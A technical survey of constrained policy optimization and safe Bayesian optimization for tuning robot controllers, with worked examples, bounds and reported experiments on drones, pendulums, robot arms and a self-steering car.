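Trust-region methods predict the next policy's cost before the robot runs it, whereas a Lagrange multiplier responds to violations that have already happened. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) introduced the best-known of these methods, CPO. The prediction is reliable only for policies close to the current one, so CPO restricts each update to a set of nearby policies, called the trust region.

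### One CPO update

CPO repeats five steps:

1. The robot runs the current policy and records a batch of data.
2. From this batch, the algorithm estimates the expected cost $J_c$, the gradient $g$ of the reward and the gradient $b$ of the cost. The gradients describe how reward and cost change with the policy's parameters.
3. It looks for the parameter change $\Delta$ that solves
$$\max_{\Delta}\ g^\top\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c+b^\top\Delta\le d,\qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta\le\delta .$$
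The matrix $H$ describes how strongly each parameter affects the choice of actions, so $\delta$ limits the change in behaviour. More precisely, it limits the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
4. Both constraints are approximations, so a line search checks the proposed policy against the recorded data and shortens the step until the estimates meet the limits.
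5. If no policy in the trust region meets the cost limit, the algorithm ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces cost fastest, $\Delta=-\sqrt{2\delta/(b^\top H^{-1}b)}\;H^{-1}b$.

Suppose a plug-insertion policy has two parameters, one for how hard the arm presses and one for how carefully it aligns the plug. Raising either one improves the reward by the same amount, so $g=(1,1)$, but only pressing harder adds cost, so $b=(10,0)$. The budget is 10 and $\delta=0.01$. If $H$ is the identity matrix, the trust region is a circle of radius 0.141.

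| Current cost | Change in pressing | Change in alignment | Predicted next cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | +0.100 | +0.100 | 6.0 |
| 9.5 | +0.050 | +0.132 | 10.0 |
| 12.0 | −0.141 | 0 | 10.6 |
| 10.6 | −0.059 | +0.129 | 10.0 |

With a cost limit of 10, the constraint has no effect when the current policy's cost is 5. At 9.5, the policy improves mainly through better alignment. At 12, even the largest allowed step cannot bring the cost down to 10, so CPO takes the cost-reducing step, and the next update can then meet the limit.

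Solving step 3 also gives a penalty weight on cost, which is 0 in the first row, 0.06 in the second and 0.15 in the last. CPO recalculates this weight from scratch at every update, so it avoids the overshoot caused by a Lagrange multiplier that accumulates past violations.

### Why the worst-case bound is too loose

Achiam and colleagues prove that if the current policy has an allowed update, the next policy's cost satisfies

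$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest difference, in any state, that choosing the next action with the new policy would make to the old policy's expected future cost. With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=1$, the permitted excess is

$$\frac{0.141\times0.99}{0.01^2}\approx1{,}400 .$$

If each step has a cost of at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-0.99)=100$. The bound is far above any total the robot could incur, so it gives no protection. The experiments in the paper used $\gamma=0.995$. With the same $\epsilon$, the bound then allows an excess of about 5,600, although the largest possible discounted total is 200.

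The bound is loose because the batch comes from states that the old policy visited. With $\delta=0.01$, an update can shift up to about 7% of the probability between actions, averaged over those states. Each changed action can lead to unfamiliar states, and the proof must cover the worst case, in which these differences add up over the effective horizon of roughly 100 steps at $\gamma=0.99$. Reducing the worst-case excess to 1 would require $\delta\approx5\times10^{-9}$, which makes each policy update about 1,400 times smaller.

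Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that updates with the full theoretical guarantee would be too small to be practical. *ProSh* (2025) objects that trust-region methods give no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training.

### What CPO achieves in simulation

CPO works much better than its bound suggests. Achiam and colleagues trained a point robot, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid to run in a circle without leaving a safe strip. They also trained the first two to collect apples while avoiding bombs. On both point-robot tasks, CPO kept the cost almost exactly at the limit. A Lagrangian version with the same trust region was less steady. On the four-legged circle task, its cost stayed roughly within the limit until about update 350, then jumped when the robot learned to run.

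In most of these experiments, the constrained cost was the number of unsafe steps plus a safety margin, which was a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. CPO also nearly met the limit without this margin. But meeting the limit still allowed some unsafe steps, since the four-legged robot's budget in the circle task was 10 and each step outside the strip cost 1.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2023) compared CPO with TRPO, the unconstrained method it extends, on moving an object with a robotic hand. CPO had fewer constraint violations throughout training but needed more data. The paper describes CPO as potentially safer for training on real robots, but its experiments did not test this.

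### How violations still happen

CPO estimates the current policy's average cost from a noisy sample of episodes. If the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 10, the average over a batch of 100 episodes has a standard error of 1. With a budget of 10, a policy whose true cost is 10 might then be estimated at 9, and CPO would allow an update that raises the true cost to 11. Since the best policy often lies at the limit, such errors can push the robot over it repeatedly.

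Errors in the cost gradient also cause violations. Achiam and colleagues found that one standard setting for estimating this gradient made the estimate much too large on the more complex robots, which led to unsafe steps.

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, report that CPO tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it. They attribute this to noisy estimates and to the constraint having no effect until the policy is close to the limit, as in the first row of the plug example.

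On-robot training benefits from a safe starting policy because an unsafe one makes violations unavoidable. If the plug policy starts with a cost of 30 and the gradients stay the same, CPO needs 14 cost-reducing steps before a 15th can meet the budget. The robot would have to run a full batch over budget before each of those 15 steps.

### Slowing down before the limit

Interior-point methods add a term to the objective that grows steeply as the policy approaches the limit. A typical version maximizes

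$$J_r(\pi)+w\,\log\big(d-J_c(\pi)\big).$$

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget, which penalizes policies that leave little margin. It also changes which policy is best. If each extra unit of cost earns one unit of reward and $w=0.5$, the best policy has a cost 0.5 below the budget. The logarithm is also undefined over budget, so the method needs a safe starting policy or a separate way to recover.

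Milosevic and colleagues avoid the change in the objective by building the barrier into the trust region. Their method, C-TRPO, measures the size of an update as the KL divergence plus a penalty for using up the safety margin. With a logarithmic barrier, the penalty is

$$\beta\big(-\ln(1-u)-u\big),$$

where $u$ is the share of the remaining margin that the update would use. With $\beta=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, an update can use at most about 13.5% of the margin. In the plug example, the cost could rise from 9.5 to about 9.57, whereas CPO goes straight to 10.

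With exact updates, a policy that started safe would never exceed the budget. In practice, the estimates contain errors, so C-TRPO also needs steps that reduce the cost. After a violation, it takes these steps until the cost falls to 80% of the budget, which prevents the policy from immediately exceeding the budget again.

Milosevic and colleagues compared ten algorithms on eight simulated tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps each. They added up each algorithm's cost above the budget over training, giving no credit for policies that were under it. C-TRPO had a lower total than the other high-reward methods and ended within budget, while CPO did not. P3O, a penalty method, had even lower excess cost but earned less reward because it stayed far below the limit. The experiments used a different barrier function for C-TRPO from the one in the example because it performed better.

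### Limiting bad episodes

CPO constrains the average cost, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still have a few very costly episodes. *TRC* (2023) keeps the trust region but constrains the average cost of the worst episodes, and *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constrains a high quantile of the cost. Both need data on rare events. If 2% of episodes exceed a limit, a batch of 100 contains only about two such episodes.

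Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use every episode instead. Their method, Canary, limits the probability that an episode's total cost $C$ exceeds a limit $\ell$. Cantelli's inequality bounds this probability using only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost:

$$\mathbb P(C\ge\ell)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\ell-\mu)^2}\qquad\text{for }\mu<\ell .$$

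The probability of exceeding the cost limit $\ell$ stays below 2% if $\mu+7\sigma\le\ell$, where $\mu$ is the average cost and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. With a limit of 150 and a standard deviation of 10, this condition requires an average cost of at most 80. If costs were normally distributed, a margin of about two standard deviations would be enough, but Tangri and Calliess found that assuming a normal distribution underestimated the risk by up to six orders of magnitude.

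If the mean is too high to correct in one update, Canary first reduces it. If only the Cantelli condition cannot be met in one update, Canary moves the policy towards meeting it. Otherwise, Canary improves the reward as usual.

The table compares Canary with a version of CPO that constrains the same probability, using 30 simulated runs per task. A run counts as safe if its average probability of exceeding the limit was at most 2% in the second half of training.

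| Task | Safe runs, CPO | Safe runs, Canary | Reward, CPO | Reward, Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a battery budget | 0% | 100% | 203 | 81 |
| Point robot among hazards | 0% | 87% | 12.1 | 4.0 |
| Crossing an icy grid | 7% | 87% | 0.96 | 0.67 |

Canary is much safer than CPO but earns between a third and two thirds less reward. The count also excludes the first half of training, when a physical robot would be most likely to break something. Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's worst-case bound to their method, but the extended bound also becomes infinitely loose as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and leaves out estimation error. It does not cover their experiments, which did not discount costs.

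### Limiting the worst single step

An episode with a low total cost can still include one violent impact. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, therefore limit the highest cost at any step of an episode. Trust-region theory works with sums, so they express this maximum as the sum of the amounts by which each step raises the highest cost so far. For example, if the cost is the force a robot arm applies, and it presses with 5, 12, 8 and 15 newtons over four steps, the increases are 5, 7, 0 and 3, which add up to the maximum of 15.

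The method then requires

$$\text{mean}+k\times\text{variance}\le w$$

for this peak, where $w$ is the limit and $k$ sets the level of caution. With a mean peak of 12 newtons, a variance of 4 and $k=1.5$, the left-hand side is 18, which meets a limit of 20. The peak then stays within the limit with a probability of at least $1-1/(k^2\psi+1)$, where $\psi$ is the smallest variance that any policy has. If $\psi=4$, that is 90%.

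The guarantee needs no model of the robot, but it depends on $\psi$, which is hard to know in advance. If some policy has a variance of 0.01, the same $k$ guarantees a probability of only 2%. Zhao and colleagues report fewer violations than earlier methods on simulated locomotion tasks. As with CPO, the theory concerns true averages and variances, which the robot can only estimate.

### Robust safe gradient flow

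The method that Mestres and colleagues used for their humanoid and drone, robust safe gradient flow, aims to keep every policy during training close to the safe set. Let $V$ be the amount by which the policy's cost exceeds the budget. At each update, the algorithm finds the direction $\xi$ closest to the reward gradient that satisfies

$$\alpha V+\nabla V^\top\xi+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2\le0,$$

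and takes a step of size $h$ in that direction. This works much like a control barrier function, but for policy parameters instead of robot motion. Below the budget, the predicted cost may use up at most a fraction $\alpha h$ of the remaining margin per update. Above the budget, it has to fall.

If the first policy is unsafe, the theory guarantees that the excess shrinks by a factor of $1-\alpha h$ per update, down to a level set by estimation errors. With the drone's settings, the excess would halve in about 46 updates. The settings for the humanoid's squatting task are so small that the guaranteed reduction over the entire training run of about 6,000 updates is only 6%.

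The theory also requires far more data than the squatting experiment used. For a network with 200,000 parameters, gradient samples of at most 1 per parameter, an error of 0.1 and a one-in-a-million chance of failure per update, the formula requires about 1.1 billion episodes per update. Each update in the experiment used 24 steps from each of 4,096 simulated robots, less than one full episode per robot. Mestres and colleagues report that the policies were still safer in practice than the guarantees imply.

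In five simulated runs of the squatting task, the method was safer than CPO and performed better. It was also safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and performed similarly. Ordinary PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well, but the right penalty varied between tasks.

The two robots only ran finished policies, so all the training data came from simulation. The squatting policy needed about 590 million steps, which would take a single humanoid 137 days without a break. The drone policy would have needed about 91 days of flight.

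### Why robots do not yet train with CPO

No one seems to have published an experiment in which a physical robot learned through CPO updates. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues note that most learning-based methods in robotics train in simulation and do not continue learning on the robot. CPO is also hard to run on a robot because every update needs a large batch of data from the current policy. It discards each batch after one update, whereas methods such as SAC can reuse old data.

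Achiam and colleagues used 50,000 to 100,000 steps per update. At ten steps per second, an arm would need 1.4 to 2.8 hours to collect one batch. Shithil and Liu's three-hour USB sessions would have allowed only one or two updates. The robot would also keep running an unsafe new policy until the next batch was complete, unless another safeguard stopped it.

Smaller batches would make updates quicker but less reliable. With 2,000 steps instead of 50,000, the batch in the earlier example would shrink from 100 episodes to four, and the standard error of the cost would rise from 1 to 5, which is half the budget. *CSPO* (2026) also criticizes trust-region methods for being computationally heavy and sensitive to approximation errors. On a robot that spends an hour or more collecting each batch, the computation would add little to the total time, but the approximation errors would still matter.

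In the closest hardware work, *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) combined TRPO with a filter that enforces constraints on a robot arm's joints and on collisions. They argued that real robots may need to satisfy constraints exactly, which CPO does not ensure. They trained their main policies for a UR5 arm in simulation, over 7,000 episodes that took about 12 hours, and then ran them on the real arm. They also showed the real arm learning to reach a fixed target near a fixed obstacle. The filter kept the arm safe there by correcting individual actions, so the experiment does not show whether a constrained policy update alone would have kept it safe.

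## Safe Bayesian optimization of controller settings

Constrained policy optimization needs large batches of data partly because it trains a neural network with thousands of weights. Many robots already run a hand-designed controller in which only a few numbers, called gains, still need adjusting. One gain might set how strongly a drone corrects position errors. Bayesian optimization can tune a handful of gains in tens of trials, which is practical on hardware. Each trial runs one choice of gains for a whole episode, so a safe version of the method has to assess new gains before the robot tries them.

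*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers that used Bayesian optimization to tune real hardware. The earliest, from 2007, optimized a robot's gait. In the review's tutorial example, a controller with four gains balances a pole on a cart. Each trial lasts 30 seconds, so 30 trials would take 15 minutes. The optimizer needs only a score for each trial, so it can tune a proprietary controller without knowledge of its internal workings.

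Ordinary Bayesian optimization is dangerous on a robot. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) point out in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* that the most informative trials usually lie far from the starting gains, so the optimizer often runs unstable controllers early on.

### Predicting an untried setting

Suppose a drone flies a test path inside a net, and one controller gain can be set anywhere from 0 to 1. After each flight, the engineers record the safety margin, the drone's smallest distance from the net. At a gain of 0.40, the margin was 0.6 m. The engineers want to know whether 0.50 or 0.70 would also be safe.

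A Gaussian process answers with an estimate and a standard deviation for every possible gain. It is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel $k(a,a')$ specifies how closely the results at two gains $a$ and $a'$ should resemble each other. A common choice is

$$k(a,a')=s^2\exp\Big(-\frac{(a-a')^2}{2\ell^2}\Big),$$

where $s$ is the typical size of the function's values and $\ell$ is the length scale, the distance over which results stay similar. After $n$ trials with results $y$, the estimate and variance at a new gain $a$ are

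$$\mu(a)=k_n(a)^\top(K_n+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma_n^2(a)=k(a,a)-k_n(a)^\top(K_n+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_n(a).$$

The vector $k_n(a)$ compares the new gain with each one already tried, the matrix $K_n$ compares the tried gains with each other, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. Unlike a learned dynamics model, this kind of Gaussian process predicts only the outcome of a trial, not the robot's motion.

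A safe optimizer uses the pessimistic estimate $\mu(a)-\beta\,\sigma_n(a)$, where $\beta$ sets the width of the confidence interval. The table shows the predictions after the single flight at 0.40, with $s=0.5$ m, $\ell=0.5$ and no measurement noise.

| Gain | Estimated margin | Standard deviation | Pessimistic, $\beta=2$ | Pessimistic, $\beta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.59 m | 0.10 m | 0.39 m | 0.29 m |
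| 0.60 | 0.55 m | 0.19 m | 0.17 m | −0.02 m |
| 0.70 | 0.50 m | 0.27 m | −0.05 m | −0.32 m |

The model accepts gains up to about 0.68 with $\beta=2$, but only up to 0.59 with $\beta=3$. The length scale matters even more. If the engineers had assumed $\ell=1$ and kept $\beta=2$, the model would have accepted gains up to 0.95 based on data from the same flight.

### The SafeOpt loop

SafeOpt is the algorithm on which most later work builds. It starts from at least one setting that engineers know to be safe, even if it performs badly, and then repeats these steps:

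1. It updates the Gaussian process with all trials so far.
2. It forms the safe set from all settings whose pessimistic safety estimate is above the threshold.
3. Within the safe set, it marks the potential maximizers, whose optimistic performance is at least as high as the best pessimistic performance.
4. It also marks the potential expanders. For these, a result at the optimistic end of the interval would bring at least one new setting into the safe set.
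5. From both groups, it tries the setting with the widest confidence interval.

The last step is choosing between improving performance and widening the safe set. The widest confidence intervals usually lie at the edge of the safe set, so the early trials tend to widen it. These trials also rule out many candidates for the best setting. In a one-dimensional example by Berkenkamp and colleagues, the algorithm had found a local maximum after 5 trials and the global maximum after 13. When the trials end, the engineers use the setting with the highest lower confidence bound on performance.

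The original SafeOpt extends the safe set using a known limit on how steeply the function can change. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped this limit because it was one more number to tune, and took the safe set directly from the Gaussian process with $\beta=2$. They tuned a controller on a real quadrotor in flight, starting from gains with poor performance, and report no failures during the experiments. This counts as on-robot training because the gains changed while the drone gathered data.

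Their version defines safety as a minimum performance score, on the reasoning that an unstable controller scores badly over a long enough flight. However, a controller can score well on average and still be briefly unsafe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) gives the example of a high-gain controller that tracks its path closely on average but overshoots and exceeds the motors' allowed limits. The paper extends SafeOpt to several safety measurements, each with its own Gaussian process, and requires a setting to be safe on all of them. It also reports quadrotor experiments.

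### Crossing an unsafe gap

SafeOpt can reach only settings that connect to the starting point through safe ones. If the drone is safe with gains from 0.2 to 0.5 and from 0.7 to 0.9 but crashes in between, a search that starts at 0.4 never finds the upper range, even if the best gain is 0.8.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) crosses such gaps by interrupting a trial before it fails. A bad controller takes some time to push a robot past its limits, so switching to a setting already known to be safe may prevent the failure. Recovery policies hand over control in the same way, but here the backup is a setting the robot has already tried.

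The backup has to work from wherever the untested controller leaves the robot, which may be a state that the usual trials never reach. GoSafe therefore has three stages. It first runs SafeOpt from the normal starting state. It then starts trials from other states to learn which settings are safe from which states. Finally, it tries settings outside the safe set and switches to a backup as soon as the robot nears the edge of the region where a backup is known to work. If a trial ends without a switch, the setting joins the safe set and SafeOpt explores around it.

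Baumann and colleagues tested this on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a pole upright at its end. They tuned two gains and required the arm and pole angles to stay within 90°. The first stage took 20 trials and the second 100. In the third, most trials ended early, but the search eventually found another safe region with a slightly better controller. In several runs of the whole procedure, the pole never dropped.

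A standard optimizer that only discourages violations reached a similar result in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. GoSafe avoided those failures but ran at least 120 trials before starting its global search. The speed comparison is not quite fair because the standard optimizer used a length scale ten times as long.

The pendulum also had a large safety margin. The backup took over as soon as the pessimistic estimate of the remaining clearance fell below 1, which is about 57° if the clearance is in radians. Some margin was necessary because the controller received measurements only 50 times a second, and a pole falling at 5 radians per second turns almost 6° between measurements.

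GoSafe divides the robot's possible states into a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about three state variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) avoids the grid by recording backups during ordinary trials. If a trial with setting $a$ is safe from start to finish, $a$ is a safe backup from every state the robot passed through, because the rest of that trial was safe. A 10-second trial sampled 50 times a second therefore yields 500 backup states without further experiments.

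During a global trial, the backup takes over if the algorithm can no longer guarantee that every state the robot might reach before the next measurement is safe. This guarantee requires a known bound on how far the robot can move between measurements. Sukhija and colleagues suggest estimating the bound from careful experiments or a simulator, but acknowledge that doing so can be difficult.

GoSafeOpt also requires the safety limit to apply to the worst moment of a trial, not to a running total. If the total cost may not exceed 10, an untested setting could accumulate 6 before the switch and the backup another 6 afterwards. Each part stays below 10, but the trial reaches 12. GoSafeOpt therefore suits a limit such as a minimum distance to an obstacle, but not the cumulative budget of a constrained Markov decision process.

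Sukhija and colleagues applied the method to a seven-joint Franka arm that had to follow a path, a task with too many state variables for GoSafe. The method found considerably better settings than SafeOpt. It is guaranteed to find the best setting only if the resulting motion stays within the region covered by backups, so it may not find a controller that moves the arm in an entirely new way.

*Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) reports that Widmer and colleagues used safe Bayesian optimization in 2023 to tune gait and feedback parameters together on real legged-robot hardware.

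### How wide the confidence interval must be

All of these methods are safe only if the true function lies inside the confidence interval. The theory provides a width that makes this true for every setting and every trial at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\beta_n=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\big(I+K_n/\lambda\big)+2\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

$R$ bounds the size of the noise, and $\lambda$ is the noise variance assumed in the model. Both are ordinary engineering quantities. The difficult quantity is $B$, an upper bound on the unknown function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions that can be built from a kernel.

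Such functions are sums of bumps shaped like the kernel. If $f=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(\cdot,x_i)$, its norm is

$$\|f\|_k=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\,\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j)} .$$

With $s=1$, a single bump of height 1 has a norm of 1. A row of 100 such bumps, spaced far apart, has a norm of 10, although it is no higher or steeper anywhere, so an engineer who knew a function's highest value and steepest slope would still not know its norm. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that an engineer could use to get a number for it from realistic prior knowledge.

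In practice, researchers set the width to a constant instead of using the formula. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2, the GoSafe experiments used 3 and Sukhija and colleagues used 4. The formula, however, always gives a width larger than $B$. If the drone's safety margin had a norm of 10, the width would have to exceed 10, and the first flight would certify gains only up to about 0.46 instead of 0.68. The constants let the robot explore, but the proof no longer applies.

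To test whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of one variable with a norm of exactly 10 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, with 20 trials per run. Final performance in the table is the share each run achieved of the possible improvement over the safety threshold.

| Confidence width | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
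|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, $\beta=2$ | 4.0% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 89% |
| Formula, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.9% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 89% |
| Formula, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82% |
| Formula, norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 77% |

The constant width worked on most functions, which is consistent with SafeOpt's good record on hardware. But an engineer tuning a particular robot whose function resembles the worst one here could expect a violation in more than a quarter of tuning runs. More caution does not easily solve this, because doubling the correct norm bound left two thirds of runs stuck at the start.

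A correct norm bound is also not enough if the kernel is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues set the length scale four times too long, up to 943 of 10,000 runs on a single function violated the limit. In the drone example, doubling the length scale doubled the distance that one flight certified.

Engineers often fit the length scale to the data during tuning. This is risky because the first trials lie close together in a safe and probably smooth region, so the fitted length scale may be too long for the region beyond it. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari et al., 2025) cites two earlier studies in which such fitting led to safety violations. It also cites a test on an autonomous race car in which some violations were reported even though only one parameter was tuned.

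Smoothness assumptions are hardest to satisfy at the edge of stability. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which every step multiplies the robot's error by a factor $a$. The error shrinks towards zero when $a=0.9999$ but grows without limit when $a=1.0001$. After 100,000 steps, an initial error of 1 has become 0.00005 in the first case and about 22,000 in the second. A safe optimizer expands towards this kind of boundary using data from the stable side.

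### Estimating the norm from data

One response is to estimate the norm during tuning. The norm of the fitted curve approaches the true norm from below, so using it directly could lead the algorithm to try unsafe settings. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) added a statistical correction in *PACSBO* and ran the method on a real Furuta pendulum. The later version by Tokmak and colleagues has a tighter estimate and a proof that the trials themselves are safe.

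The method generates 1,000 random functions that all pass through the measured results, within the noise, but behave differently elsewhere. It calculates the norm of each function, discards some of the largest norms and uses the largest one left as the bound. With the settings used in the experiments, it may discard almost 80 norms. A neural network supplies a second estimate that can only raise the bound. As the robot collects more results, the random functions become more alike and the bound gets tighter.

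When tested on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm twice. It then tuned two controller gains on a real Furuta pendulum in 30 trials. All the trials were safe, and the controller improved significantly.

The guarantee is weaker than this record. Tokmak and colleagues allowed a 10% chance that the norm bound is too low and a 1% chance that the confidence interval fails for other reasons. The proof therefore guarantees, with 99% confidence, only an 89% probability that every trial is safe. It also assumes that the norms of the random functions and of the real function come from the same probability distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the distribution that produced the real robot, so the random functions amount to a prior belief about it. The method replaces a guess about a single number with a guess about the kind of function to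 expect, which the data can at least partly correct.

### Limiting the slope instead

Fiedler and colleagues went back to the slope limit that Berkenkamp and colleagues had removed, and made it the only basis for safety. In their method, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), the Gaussian process still chooses which trial is most useful, but it has no influence on which settings count as safe. If a trial at setting $a$ gives a measured margin $y$, the noise is at most $E$ and the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of the setting, then a new setting $a'$ is safe when

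$$y-E-L\,|a-a'|\ge0 .$$

For the drone, let the noise be at most 0.1 m and the slope at most 2 m per unit of gain. The measured margin of 0.6 m then allows a move of

$$\frac{0.6-0.1}{2}=0.25,$$

so every gain from 0.15 to 0.65 is safe. Suppose the drone next flies at 0.65 and the margin there is 0.3 m. The rule then allows a further move of 0.1, to 0.75. If the margin at 0.75 is only 0.1 m, the search stops in that direction, because the noise could account for the entire margin.

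The proof is that the true margin at the tried setting is at least $y-E$ and can fall by at most $L\,|a-a'|$ between that setting and the new one. It doesn't use probability, the kernel or $\beta$, so engineers can adjust the kernel and $\beta$ during tuning without affecting safety. On the 100 test functions, LoSBO had no violations, almost every run started exploring, and final performance was 91%, higher than for any version in the table.

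However, these tests gave LoSBO the true maximum slope plus 10%, so they do not show what happens when the slope is wrong. If the drone's margin can really change by 3 m per unit of gain, the flight at 0.65 could have a margin of −0.25 m and hit the net. Tokmak and colleagues object that estimating a slope limit is about as hard as estimating the norm. Fiedler and colleagues agree that the robot cannot learn the limit by experiment, since those experiments would already have to be safe.

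Control engineers can use physics or a simulation to check an assumed limit on the slope, such as "a 10% change in this gain moves the drone by at most 20 cm". They cannot check an assumption about an RKHS norm this way. The slope assumption is therefore easier to examine, but it is no more likely to be true.

Menn and colleagues tested the rule on an Opel Astra that steered itself around a closed track at up to about 55 km/h. They tuned the steering controller under two constraints. The car had to stay within 2 m of its planned path. After a simulated 1 m sideways disturbance on the straight, it also had to turn no faster than 0.2 radians per second, which rules out controllers that oscillate.

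They first tuned one parameter over 15 trials and improved the performance score by 70%. Starting from a setting found in that run, they tuned all three parameters over 13 trials and gained another 28%. There were no safety violations. Each trial was one lap, and because the car could not stop after every lap, the algorithm chose the next setting during the current lap. It computed the safe set from completed laps only.

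This is on-robot training on a heavy, fast machine, but even a violation rate of 10% per lap could have produced no violations in 28 laps. The slope limits came from expert knowledge and simulation. For the turning constraint, the researchers assumed a slope of 1.5 on the car after using 3 in simulation, which doubles the step that a given margin allows. Communication errors also gave the optimizer some false measurements. If any of these measurements were off by more than the assumed noise bound, the safety proof did not cover the laps that followed, although the car stayed safe.

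Menn and colleagues simulated each method 100 times per task. On this task, neither the slope rule nor the version of SafeOpt for several constraints, run with well-chosen settings, had any violations. These results do not show which method is safer, so the reason to prefer the slope rule is that its assumption is easier to judge.

### More gains

Safe Bayesian optimization becomes much harder with every additional controller gain. SafeOpt checks each point on a grid of settings. With 100 values per gain, the grid has a million points for three gains and a trillion for six. Fiedler and colleagues consider the method impractical beyond about three gains.

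Their second algorithm avoids the grid. Under the slope rule, each trial certifies a ball of settings around it as safe, so a standard optimizer can search inside each ball separately. Tokmak and colleagues instead place small cubes around the tried settings and use a fine grid in each. In simulation, they trained walking policies with reinforcement learning, changed the robot's environment and then tuned a constant correction for each motor command. On a robot with eight such corrections, SafeOpt's grid was too coarse for noticeable progress, while the local method improved the policy without violations.

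Better computation does not reduce the number of trials. A move of 0.25 in either direction covers half the range of a single gain. With three gains, a ball of radius 0.25 covers 6.5% of the possible settings, and with six it covers 0.13%. The slope limit may also have to rise. Menn and colleagues assumed a slope of 4 for the distance from the path when they tuned one parameter, but 10 when they tuned three. With the higher slope, a lap with a margin of 1.2 m and noise of 0.1 m would allow a move of 0.11 instead of 0.275.

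*Learning-based legged locomotion* describes how some researchers first compress many parameters into a few and then optimize those. A neural network policy with thousands of weights still has far too many parameters for safe Bayesian optimization, so the method suits final adjustments to a controller whose structure is already right.

### When the robot changes

SafeOpt never removes a setting from the safe set. This makes sense if the same gains always give the same result apart from noise, but a robot's parts wear, its battery drains and its load changes. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, note that the trials themselves cause wear, which is another reason to run few of them.

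We can use the slope rule to calculate how quickly old measurements become less useful. Suppose wear reduces the drone's margin by up to 0.01 m per flight. After 20 flights, the original measurement at 0.40 supports a margin of only $0.6-0.1-0.2=0.3$ m, and the permitted move shrinks from 0.25 to 0.15. After 50 flights, it supports no margin, so the drone would need a new measurement to show that even its starting gain is still safe. Under the ordinary rule, every gain from 0.15 to 0.65 would still count as safe.

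A sudden change is worse because an allowance for gradual change doesn't cover it. If someone attaches a heavier camera, the data from all earlier flights come from a drone with different dynamics. The engineers then have to return to gains they know are safe with the new load and rebuild the safe set.

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) accounts for gradual changes in the robot with a kernel that depends on time as well as on the settings. As a trial ages, its result has less influence on the current estimate, and the confidence interval at those settings widens again. But the engineers have to specify how fast the robot can change, and if they underestimate it, the algorithm will give old trials too much weight for too long.

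## How safety is lost between simulation and robot

A simulator's dynamics differ from those of the real robot. Training in simulation measures a policy's expected cost only under the simulator's dynamics, so a policy that meets its safety budget in simulation can exceed it on the robot. Similarly, a safety critic trained on simulator data estimates how risky an action is for the simulated robot, and the real risk may be much higher.

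### How a small error grows

Suppose that for every state and action, the simulator's probability of reaching any set of next states is wrong by at most $e$, and that each step costs at most $C$. For the same policy, the expected discounted costs then satisfy

$$\big|J_c^{\text{robot}}-J_c^{\text{sim}}\big|\le\frac{\gamma\,e\,C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The future cost from any state is at most $C/(1-\gamma)$, so one wrong transition changes the expected future cost by at most $eC/(1-\gamma)$. Such an error can occur at every step, which contributes the other factor, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The bound follows from a standard lemma that *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses to analyse transfer from simulation.

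With $\gamma=0.99$, $e=0.001$ and $C=1$, the error bound is 9.9, and the maximum cost is 100. If the safety budget is 5, the bound cannot guarantee that a policy is safe with a simulator accurate to 0.1% per step, even if the policy's simulated cost is zero.

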